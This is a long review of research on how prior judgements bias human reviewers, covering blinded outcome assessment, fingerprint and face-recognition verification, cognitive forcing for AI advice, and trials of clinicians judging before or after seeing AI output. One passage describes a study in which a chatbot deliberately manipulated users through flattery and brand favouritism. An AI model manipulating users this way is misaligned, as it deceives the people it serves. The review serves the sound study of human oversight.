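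These tests covered few trials and used crude scores, so their failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Subjective judgements and assessors with a stake in the result are still sensible priorities for blinding. By the same reasoning, hiding the AI's answer should matter more when a reviewer rates the quality of an argument than when they check a sum, and more when the reviewer helped build the system.

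### When blinding fails

Some trials don't try to blind the people who assess outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of orthopaedic trauma trials that found no blinded outcome assessment in 90% of the trials it examined. Even when trials try to blind assessors, the evidence can reveal the treatment. The 2012 review had to exclude, for example, trials in which the assessors' radiographs showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. An implant is hard to disguise on an X-ray, whereas physicists can mask a number by adding a hidden offset. Patients can also reveal the treatment by talking about it.

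A blinded assessor may still receive biased material. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a blinded committee that decides whether a patient suffered an adverse event. If the committee relies on a summary by a researcher who knows which treatment the patient received, that researcher may have overstated or understated details of the event. A reviewer who cannot see an AI's diagnosis but works from the AI's summary of the patient's records has the same problem.

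A blinded committee that sees only the events reported by non-blinded clinicians can reject false reports but cannot find events the clinicians missed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such trials out of their comparison. In AI review, the equivalent is a blinded reviewer who sees only the cases that the AI flagged.

To test whether blinding has worked, researchers can ask assessors to guess each patient's treatment. If the two treatment groups are the same size, random guesses should be right about half the time. The share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones is then close to 0 if the assessors can't tell who received which treatment and 1 if they always guess correctly. An assessor who guesses correctly for 65 patients out of 100 scores 0.30. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial by LeLaurin and colleagues in which assessors' guesses were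 significantly associated with participants' actual groups. Participants' remarks may have given the assessors clues.

Assessors can guess a patient's treatment correctly even when the blinding has worked. If a treatment works well, an assessor may see that a patient has recovered and infer that the patient received it. The guess then follows from the outcome and may not have affected the assessment. Asking assessors to guess before the outcome is known, and to give their reasons, helps to distinguish such guesses from those that result from failed blinding.

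A team that hides an AI's answers could run the same test by asking reviewers what they think the AI concluded. Reviewers will often guess correctly because they and the AI both got the case right, so the team should look at cases where the AI was wrong. If reviewers name the AI's wrong answer more often than people who have seen only the evidence, they have probably learned it, perhaps from a screen layout that revealed it or by privately asking the same AI.

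## Fingerprint and face comparison after a computer search

Fingerprint examiners have been checking computer suggestions for decades. A search system lists people who may have left a print at a crime scene, and an examiner decides whether any of them did. The system ranks the candidates by similarity, so the examiner sees another judgement of the case itself, unlike a clinical trial assessor who learns which treatment a patient received. Face-recognition software presents its results in much the same way.

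### A list with a favourite at the top

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe how a search works. An examiner first decides whether the print from the crime scene, called the mark, is good enough to search. The software or the examiner then picks out its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and the system searches its database for prints with a similar arrangement. It returns the closest prints in order, each with a similarity score. The examiner typically compares the mark with the top 10 to 20.

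The order is useful because when the system finds the true match, it usually ranks it first. But an examiner who knows this may accept the first candidate too easily or skim the rest. Hasty acceptance is riskier with a large database, because the more prints a system searches, the more likely it is to find a stranger's print that closely resembles the mark, which examiners call a close non-match.

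In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of candidates in a list affects examiners. During their normal casework, 23 examiners received a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers moved to first place, last place or near either end.

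Examiners were more likely to make a false match at the top of the list, and they did so even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match affected how often they missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners also spent more time on whichever print came first. Since the researchers chose the positions, the quality of the prints cannot explain these effects. The examiners were professionals, unlike the participants in most such experiments.

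In an earlier report on the same research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) wrote that the similarity scores had no effect on the examiners. Stewart and Kukucka got mixed results when they asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, but the 110 who identified someone split about evenly among the three. Even the effect on the ratings is uncertain, because the candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first.

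Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police were considering removing the score and shuffling the list. Shuffling should reduce false matches at the top of the list, but it could increase misses. Suppose the system puts the true match first in 95% of the lists that contain it, and examiners miss 5% of true matches in first place and 15% of those lower down. They miss 5.5% overall, but if the police shuffle a list of 15 and the examiners' habits don't change, they miss about 14%. Examiners who know that the order is random would probably look harder at the lower candidates, but that takes time.

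### Faces labelled "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied a simpler case, in which people see a verdict on a single pair of faces. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs and analysed the answers of 343, leaving out those who failed an easy check with celebrity faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the pair to be the same person or different people. For each pair, half of the volunteers in a labelled group saw "same" and half saw "different", so the labels were right half the time.

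| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly matched | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

Howard and colleagues tested whether the labels distracted people from the faces, making them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, or changed their criterion, meaning how alike two faces must look before they call them the same person. They found a change only in the criterion. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not help much, because the labels don't seem to have made these volunteers worse at comparing the faces.

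Averaged over the matching and non-matching pairs in the table, volunteers were right about 78% of the time when the label was correct and 71% when it was wrong. This gap is much smaller than the one among the radiologists given wrong mammogram categories. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions, whereas these volunteers had no such reason to trust the labels.

Labels had almost the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said this about computers. If a reviewer says they distrust AI, that is therefore poor evidence that its answers will not influence them.

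Skill may not protect people either. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people simulated security footage, sometimes with a statement that the person in it did or did not match a target face. Being correctly told that the faces matched made participants faster, more confident and more accurate. The effect did not depend on how good participants were at recognising faces, but only one scored high enough to count as a "super-recogniser", so the study provides little evidence about the most skilled people.

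A good algorithm would be right far more often than those labels, and reviewers can then do harm by overruling it. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people overruled many of a simulated system's correct decisions. Combining judgements made separately may work better. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* found that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements.

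### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose computer search returned a list of candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. One FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's, and colleagues who knew this conclusion confirmed it. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. Spanish police, who had disputed the match, then identified the print as an Algerian man's, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

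The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who has seen a clear reference print can find its features in a blurred mark and count them as evidence of a match. According to *Biased and Biasing*, partly in response to this finding, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners finish analysing the mark before they look at a suspect's print.

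The first examiner's influence may not be the only reason the verification failed. Gibb and Riemen note that the review of the case also pointed to an unusual similarity between the two prints, and the system had searched a huge database for exactly such similarities. Blinding could have removed the influence, but a verifier who knew nothing of the first conclusion would still have faced the same resemblance and might have made the same mistake.

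### Linear sequential unmasking

Krane, Ford and colleagues, a group of scientists and lawyers, had already proposed a similar order of work for DNA evidence in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population. The analyst sees suspects' profiles last. A case manager, who knows the background, decides what to test and keeps irrelevant details from the analyst.

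That proposal let analysts revise their first interpretation freely if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change only makes it visible. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, restricts such changes:

1. The examiner analyses the mark without seeing any reference print, and records its features and their confidence in that analysis.
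2. The examiner sees the reference print and compares the two.
3. If the comparison reveals an oversight, the examiner may revise the first analysis within limits set beforehand, and documents each change.

A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also set limits by confidence, so that an examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden. Dror and colleagues did not test which limit works best, but they cite an FBI study in which the examiner behind an erroneous identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the reference print.

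Experimental evidence also supports documenting the mark first. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more inclined to call a mark suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a reference print that did not match. This happened even with highly unsuitable marks.

The expanded version of the method, LSU-E, covers forensic decisions that involve no reference sample. Examiners begin with the evidence itself, so a pathologist, for example, examines the body before learning anything else. They then see other information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that laboratories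 can use to apply these three criteria. By these criteria, a reviewer should see an AI's answer late, because it is relevant but strongly biasing.

### Blind and non-blind verification

Linear sequential unmasking controls what one examiner sees and when. Verification adds a second examiner. In non-blind verification, the second examiner knows what the first concluded. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an examiner who hands over a case and says it is an easy identification. A junior verifier may also hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

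The Dutch police build blind verification into their search software. One examiner launches the search and another reviews the candidates. If the reviewer finds a likely match, two more examiners analyse the mark separately, and neither can open the other's work. Each sees the proposed reference print only after analysing the mark. If the two disagree, three further examiners may work on the case independently and then meet to discuss it. If the three still disagree, the most cautious opinion stands.

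Even with this blinding, a verifier who knows the workflow can guess the earlier conclusion, because marks reach the two verifiers only after a colleague has found a likely match. Laboratories could fix this by mixing the suspect's print with similar prints from people known to be innocent. In the experiments in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, such line-ups reduced incorrect matches, even when used only for verification to save resources. A team reviewing AI output could likewise mix in cases that the AI had not flagged.

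Misleading information can also make experts reject matches, the opposite of the FBI's mistake in the Mayfield case. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) showed each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had previously judged to match, but described it as the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Most of the experts abandoned their earlier conclusion.

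Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, came closer to actual verification. They gave 43 experts six comparisons. Some saw conclusions supposedly reached by a famous examiner or a competent colleague, and the rest saw none. Seeing a conclusion made experts more reluctant to declare a match. Such caution prevents false matches but may cause misses, which are already the more common error. Gibb and Riemen cite a study in which examiners made false matches 0.1% of the time and missed 7.5% of true matches.

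### Objections and adoption

Some practitioners object that examiners need context, and supporters of masking agree that they need some. A fingerprint examiner should know what surface a mark came from and how a technician developed it, but not whether the suspect has a criminal record. In another task in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 51% of the participants who identified someone chose the candidate said to have committed similar crimes, though the researchers had assigned that history at random.

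A harder version of the objection is that even a criminal record can make a conclusion more accurate. Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who uses it may be right for the wrong reason, and that a court may then count the same fact twice. This reply depends on a judge or jury combining the evidence later. When a single reviewer makes the final decision, nobody else will add the information that the procedure withheld, so that reviewer should eventually see everything relevant.

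Others doubt that the problem is large enough to justify new rules. The biologist Jeffrey Wells responded to the 2008 proposal that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so laboratories could not tell whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume analysts were immune to an effect found in so many other settings. Brent Ostrum, another critic, checked the eight studies they cited and found that several had tested only students, and that the two with qualified fingerprint experts had five and six participants.

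Staffing and delay are practical obstacles. Police departments press examiners to work faster, and the full Dutch procedure can take eight examiners for one mark. The Dutch police therefore ask investigators whether the final stage is necessary, and often it isn't, because other prints already identify the same person. Sequential unmasking by a single examiner should take much less work, since it mainly changes the order of existing tasks. Dror and colleagues admit that recording confidence adds a little work. A border officer, who has only seconds to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, may not have time even for that.

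Adoption is uneven. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2023), in *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?*, found little agreement among practising examiners about what case information they can access. In the United States, OSAC, whose committees develop forensic standards, lists the effect of case information on fingerprint examiners as a medium-priority research need in *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025). It says the results could support specific recommendations on sequential unmasking.

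Face-recognition searches have even fewer safeguards. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents using the technology had completed formal training in it. They recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. Alternatively, users could record a decision before seeing the scores and change it afterward, as long as they document the change.

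## Making people think before they accept AI advice

Recording a decision before looking at a face-recognition system's scores is an example of a cognitive forcing function. Most such steps still let the reviewer see the AI's answer, but are meant to change how the reviewer uses it.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many misdiagnoses happen because doctors put information together badly, even though they have the knowledge they need. A forcing function intervenes during the diagnosis itself, whereas teaching medical students about common biases relies on them remembering the lesson years later. Examples include a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor pauses, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

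Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea for AI advice. They cite studies suggesting that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on ways to reduce anchoring, reports that some researchers see methodological problems in the studies of teaching, so the comparison is uncertain.

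The usual explanation of why forcing should work is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on shortcuts (System 1) from slow, deliberate, effortful thinking (System 2). System 1 is often good enough, and much of an expert's skill lies in recognising familiar patterns quickly. But a person who receives a stream of AI suggestions is unlikely to reason carefully about each one. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI.

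On this account, explanations may not help much, because people can take the mere presence of one as a sign that the AI is competent. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes another way to understand forcing, in which people weigh effort against benefit. They may accept an AI's answer unchecked to save the effort of checking it, but someone who has already had to work out their own answer saves much less by copying the AI's. If this is right, designers could also reduce over-reliance by making answers easier to check. The paper's five experiments, with 731 participants, support this. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong,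 Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Neither account is well established. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue that researchers keep developing remedies for over-reliance, with mixed results, but do little to explain how people combine AI output with their own thinking.

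### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

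The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. In each block of 12 scored meals, it was right about nine and wrong about three. Its errors looked like failures of image recognition. On a plate of salmon, rice and broccoli, for example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing something else. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive participant could notice that the rice was missing.

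Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One version of this ordinary design also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation but changed how people got to it:

- **Answer first:** participants chose both ingredients unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
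- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** the suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

Only the first of these is a human-first workflow. Unlike some of the medical versions, none of them required people to rule out an alternative.

| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
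|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw ordinary explanations were 41 percentage points less likely to find the right ingredient than people working alone. Cognitive forcing narrowed that gap by 19 points, or 46%. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, it narrowed a 15-point gap by 6 points, or 40%. Participants still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions. Some would have made a mistake anyway, since people working alone were right on only 49% of these meals, but people working alone still did much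 better than either group with AI.

The content of the explanations may be one reason that forcing did not recover more. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that such forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice and do little to help people consider other options. For example, if the AI had overlooked the rice, its explanation compared substitutes for some other ingredient.

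Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals, perhaps because it helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when the AI was right. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals. The averages in the table imply that participants found the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on the remaining quarter. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, and the loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Both groups were well below the 75% that the AI achieved alone.

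The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but the experiment had only about 44 blocks of meals for each design with AI, and three wrong suggestions per block, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. The result is therefore not good evidence that a 30-second delay works as well as making people answer first. Adding the confidence score to the ordinary explanations also made no significant difference.

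The setting also limits what the experiment can show. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. The researchers excluded another 49 people because they chose ingredients that were not on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one non-critical task, but they expect similar effects elsewhere because experts also use mental shortcuts when making important decisions.

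### Who disliked forcing, and who benefited

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. They rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. They rated the task equally difficult with either kind of support, and preferred both to working without AI.

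Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance. They base this mainly on correlations showing that participants who trusted or liked a system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But anyone who distrusts an AI, for whatever reason, is less likely to follow its mistakes, so the correlations do not show that cognitive forcing works only if people dislike it.

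Professional reviewers of AI output might tolerate the extra effort better than people doing a short online task. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more willing to accept it, but thinks consumers usually abandon systems that require it.

The team also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, but that depends on which outcome is measured. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, which is almost as large a gain. The share who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers,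 an increase that could be due to chance. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not establish that the groups benefited differently.

People who enjoy effortful thinking still over-relied on the AI. When its advice came with ordinary explanations, people who scored high on this trait followed 77% of its wrong ingredient choices, and low scorers followed 50%. Low scorers made more mistakes of their own instead.

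High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations, while low scorers rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. They did not test this, and a stricter design might be less acceptable than the ones they used.

### Judging first in other tasks

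According to Buçinca and colleagues, a 2019 study by Green and Chen had already found that people made better decisions with an answer-first design, in which they made their own decision before seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, see the recommendation first, or work without AI. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

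Each trainee who had AI received six recommendations that matched the experts' answers and six that were misleading but sounded professional. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered to speak in class but took notes, finished tasks and participated in other ways. The misleading recommendation was based on the inference that the student was not engaged, and it emphasised calling on students at random.

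When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of answering correctly as the AI-first group (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 30% of the AI-first group's answers had been correct, this would correspond to 45% among those who judged first. Trainees who judged first were also less likely to copy both parts of the misleading recommendation. The AI-first group could also review and change its answers, so answering twice does not alone explain the benefit.

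When the recommendation was right, the odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times as high among trainees who judged first, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.13. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment does not show that judging first is harmless. If 70% of answers had been correct among trainees who saw the AI's recommendation first, the interval would allow for 58% to 72% among those who judged first. Yan says the experiment was not designed to show that the two orders were equivalent. Half of the recommendations were misleading, so the benefits of judging first counted for much more than they would with a reliable AI.

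Judging first does not always protect people, even from a poor AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no overall benefit from judging first among 48 physicians and final-year medical students whose AI became steadily less reliable.

### Showing part of the explanation

A designer can also show the AI's answer immediately and withhold part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on this idea. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

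Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This doesn't fit the theory behind forcing well, because the version that left people more to work out was less effective. It fits the cost-benefit account better. Someone who can see every step of a proposed path can probably check it more easily than they could find the shortest path themselves. In the meal experiment, by contrast, participants had to notice that an ingredient was missing, and the figures for the suggested replacements didn't help them do that.

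### Questions about an AI's plan

In most of these experiments, people accept or reject a short answer. Many AI systems now plan a longer piece of work and then carry it out, which gives the reviewer much more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied whether questions about the plan would help reviewers. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as an irrelevant or missing step, and carried each error through to the draft.

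Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

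People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the what-if question over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions. Their results are evidence that it works better than the what-if question, but much weaker evidence that it works better than asking nothing.

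A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes this harder to answer. As published, it implies that the question about assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those in the control group, although raw accuracy was highest in the assumptions group. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in this analysis, which could explain both conflicts. If so, the analysis would support asking about assumptions, but otherwise it is evidence against doing so.

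In separate interviews with 12 participants, the questions led some who had initially concentrated on the draft to go back to steps of the plan they had skipped, or to the source material. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so a team choosing a procedure should not rely on such ratings.

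### When forcing adds little

A simple warning may work as well as one that requires a written reply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and, in some groups, warned people when it detected a tactic. Other groups received a briefing beforehand. Each approach had one version that invited people to reflect and another that required a written reply.

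Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Immediate warnings that required no reply reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to reply to the warnings, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that requiring a reply made the warnings less effective, but it provides no evidence that the extra effort was worthwhile.

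Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues that, like the meal study, tested three forcing interventions and measured need for cognition. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases using biased AI recommendations. None of the interventions reduced the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The results may differ from the meal study's partly because of the task, since a person can see in a photograph the rice that an AI has missed but can't check a prediction of violence as directly.

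Because forcing takes effort and may cause people to reject good advice, Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving it for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A system would have to predict these cases, for example from the AI's uncertainty and the reviewer's need for cognition. Communications of the ACM reports that the Harvard group behind the meal experiment has since built a system that asks users questions to estimate how much they will rely on the AI, and intervenes more when necessary. Selecting cases by the AI's uncertainty alone would miss its confident errors, which reviewers may be especially inclined to accept.

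## Doctors who diagnose before or after seeing the AI's answer

Most participants in the cognitive forcing experiments did an unfamiliar task for a small payment. Doctors diagnose for a living and have settled habits, so they might respond differently to a rule that makes them answer before seeing the AI's answer.

### Veterinary radiologists and dog X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet-healthcare company that was considering both. Eleven saw the AI's answers first (AI-first) and eight gave their own first (human-first). Median experience was nine years in both groups. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. The human-first group answered for each image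 before clicking a button to reveal the scores and triangles, and could then change their answers.

The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the right answer. They chose images that those experts had disagreed on, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

| Outcome | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
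| Reported a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy (the AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Share of images where the reader found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Agreement was high in both groups because only 7% of the findings were present and the form was preset to "no", so the reader and the AI were mostly agreeing that a dog did not have a given finding.

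The AI's influence is easier to see around the 60% threshold for flagging a finding. Findings with scores of 59% and 61% are about equally likely to be present, but the AI marks only the second with a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues therefore measured how much the chance of reporting a finding jumped at the threshold. It jumped by 24 percentage points among AI-first readers and by 11 among human-first readers.

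The human-first jump is puzzling, because those readers had answered before they saw any flags. Afterwards they added only 47 of the roughly 1,160 findings the AI had flagged, or about 4%. The rest of the jump may be due to chance or a poor fit of the statistical model near the threshold. If the same problem affected both groups, the difference of 0.13 between them is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flags first than the full 0.24.

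Seeing the AI's answer first had little effect on how often readers reported findings that need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, 67% of readers who saw its answer first reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who diagnosed first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that readers worked harder on the urgent findings, but had not planned this analysis in advance.

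### Why accuracy hardly differed

On a yes-or-no question, a reader who switches to the AI's answer either corrects a mistake or makes one. A two-point rise in agreement with the AI could therefore raise accuracy by at most two points, and only if the AI was right in every case where a reader switched.

Only 52% of the findings that the AI flagged were present. Readers who saw the AI's answer first accepted more flags, but this probably lost them about as many correct answers as it gained. When the AI did not flag a finding, the finding was absent almost 99% of the time. AI-first readers reported slightly fewer of these unflagged findings, which could account for most of their one-point advantage in accuracy. An advantage that small could also be due to chance.

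Fogliato and colleagues also separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, using the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. When the AI was right, AI-first readers were 96% accurate and human-first readers 94%. When it was wrong, AI-first readers were 62% accurate and human-first readers 66%. Judging first seems to have led readers to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes, but also fewer of its correct answers. All these differences are uncertain because the study had so few readers.

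### What human-first readers did with the advice

Human-first readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most of the 10,560 already matched the AI's, and the readers revised about 5% of those that did not. They were more willing to add a finding than to withdraw one. The published percentages imply that they added about one in ten of the findings they had left out but the AI had flagged, and withdrew only about one in forty of the findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged.

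The researchers had expected the human-first order to take longer, but it did not. However, readers' average times ranged from little more than a minute per image to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Human-first readers also often spent little time on the AI's output, possibly because they made little use of it.

Readers could also say whether they wanted a colleague's second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, AI-first readers wanted one 11% of the time and human-first readers 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. AI-first readers apparently took disagreement with the AI as a reason to check further, which is useful. They were less likely to ask when they and the AI both reported a finding, which is risky if both are wrong.

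Human-first readers found the AI useful less often than the other group, and the gap grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five images to about 30 for the last five. They also rated the AI lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2), although they took no longer than the other group.

### Physicians working with a chatbot

A chatbot can give its reasons and answer questions, so doctors may find it more persuasive than a red triangle. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports the same main results.

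The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use the chatbot from the start. The 43 in the human-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. They read its analysis and a comparison of its answers with theirs, then revised or kept their own. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded it out of 19 points.

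The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the human-first group 82%. The average without AI, 75%, came from the human-first group's own first answers, not from a separate group of physicians, so some of their seven-point improvement may have come from taking a second look. They could also have tried less hard the first time because they knew help was coming, although physicians without AI had a similar median score, 74%, on the same cases in an earlier trial.

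The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first, which rules out a large advantage for judging first but does not show that the two orders are equally good.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). These parts carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so the advantage adds only about two points to the total score, but they affect a patient's care most directly. The score difference was one of several secondary outcomes, and the groups differed in more than when they saw the AI's answer. Comparing the doctor's answers with the AI's was a standard step for the human-first group but optional for the AI-first group.

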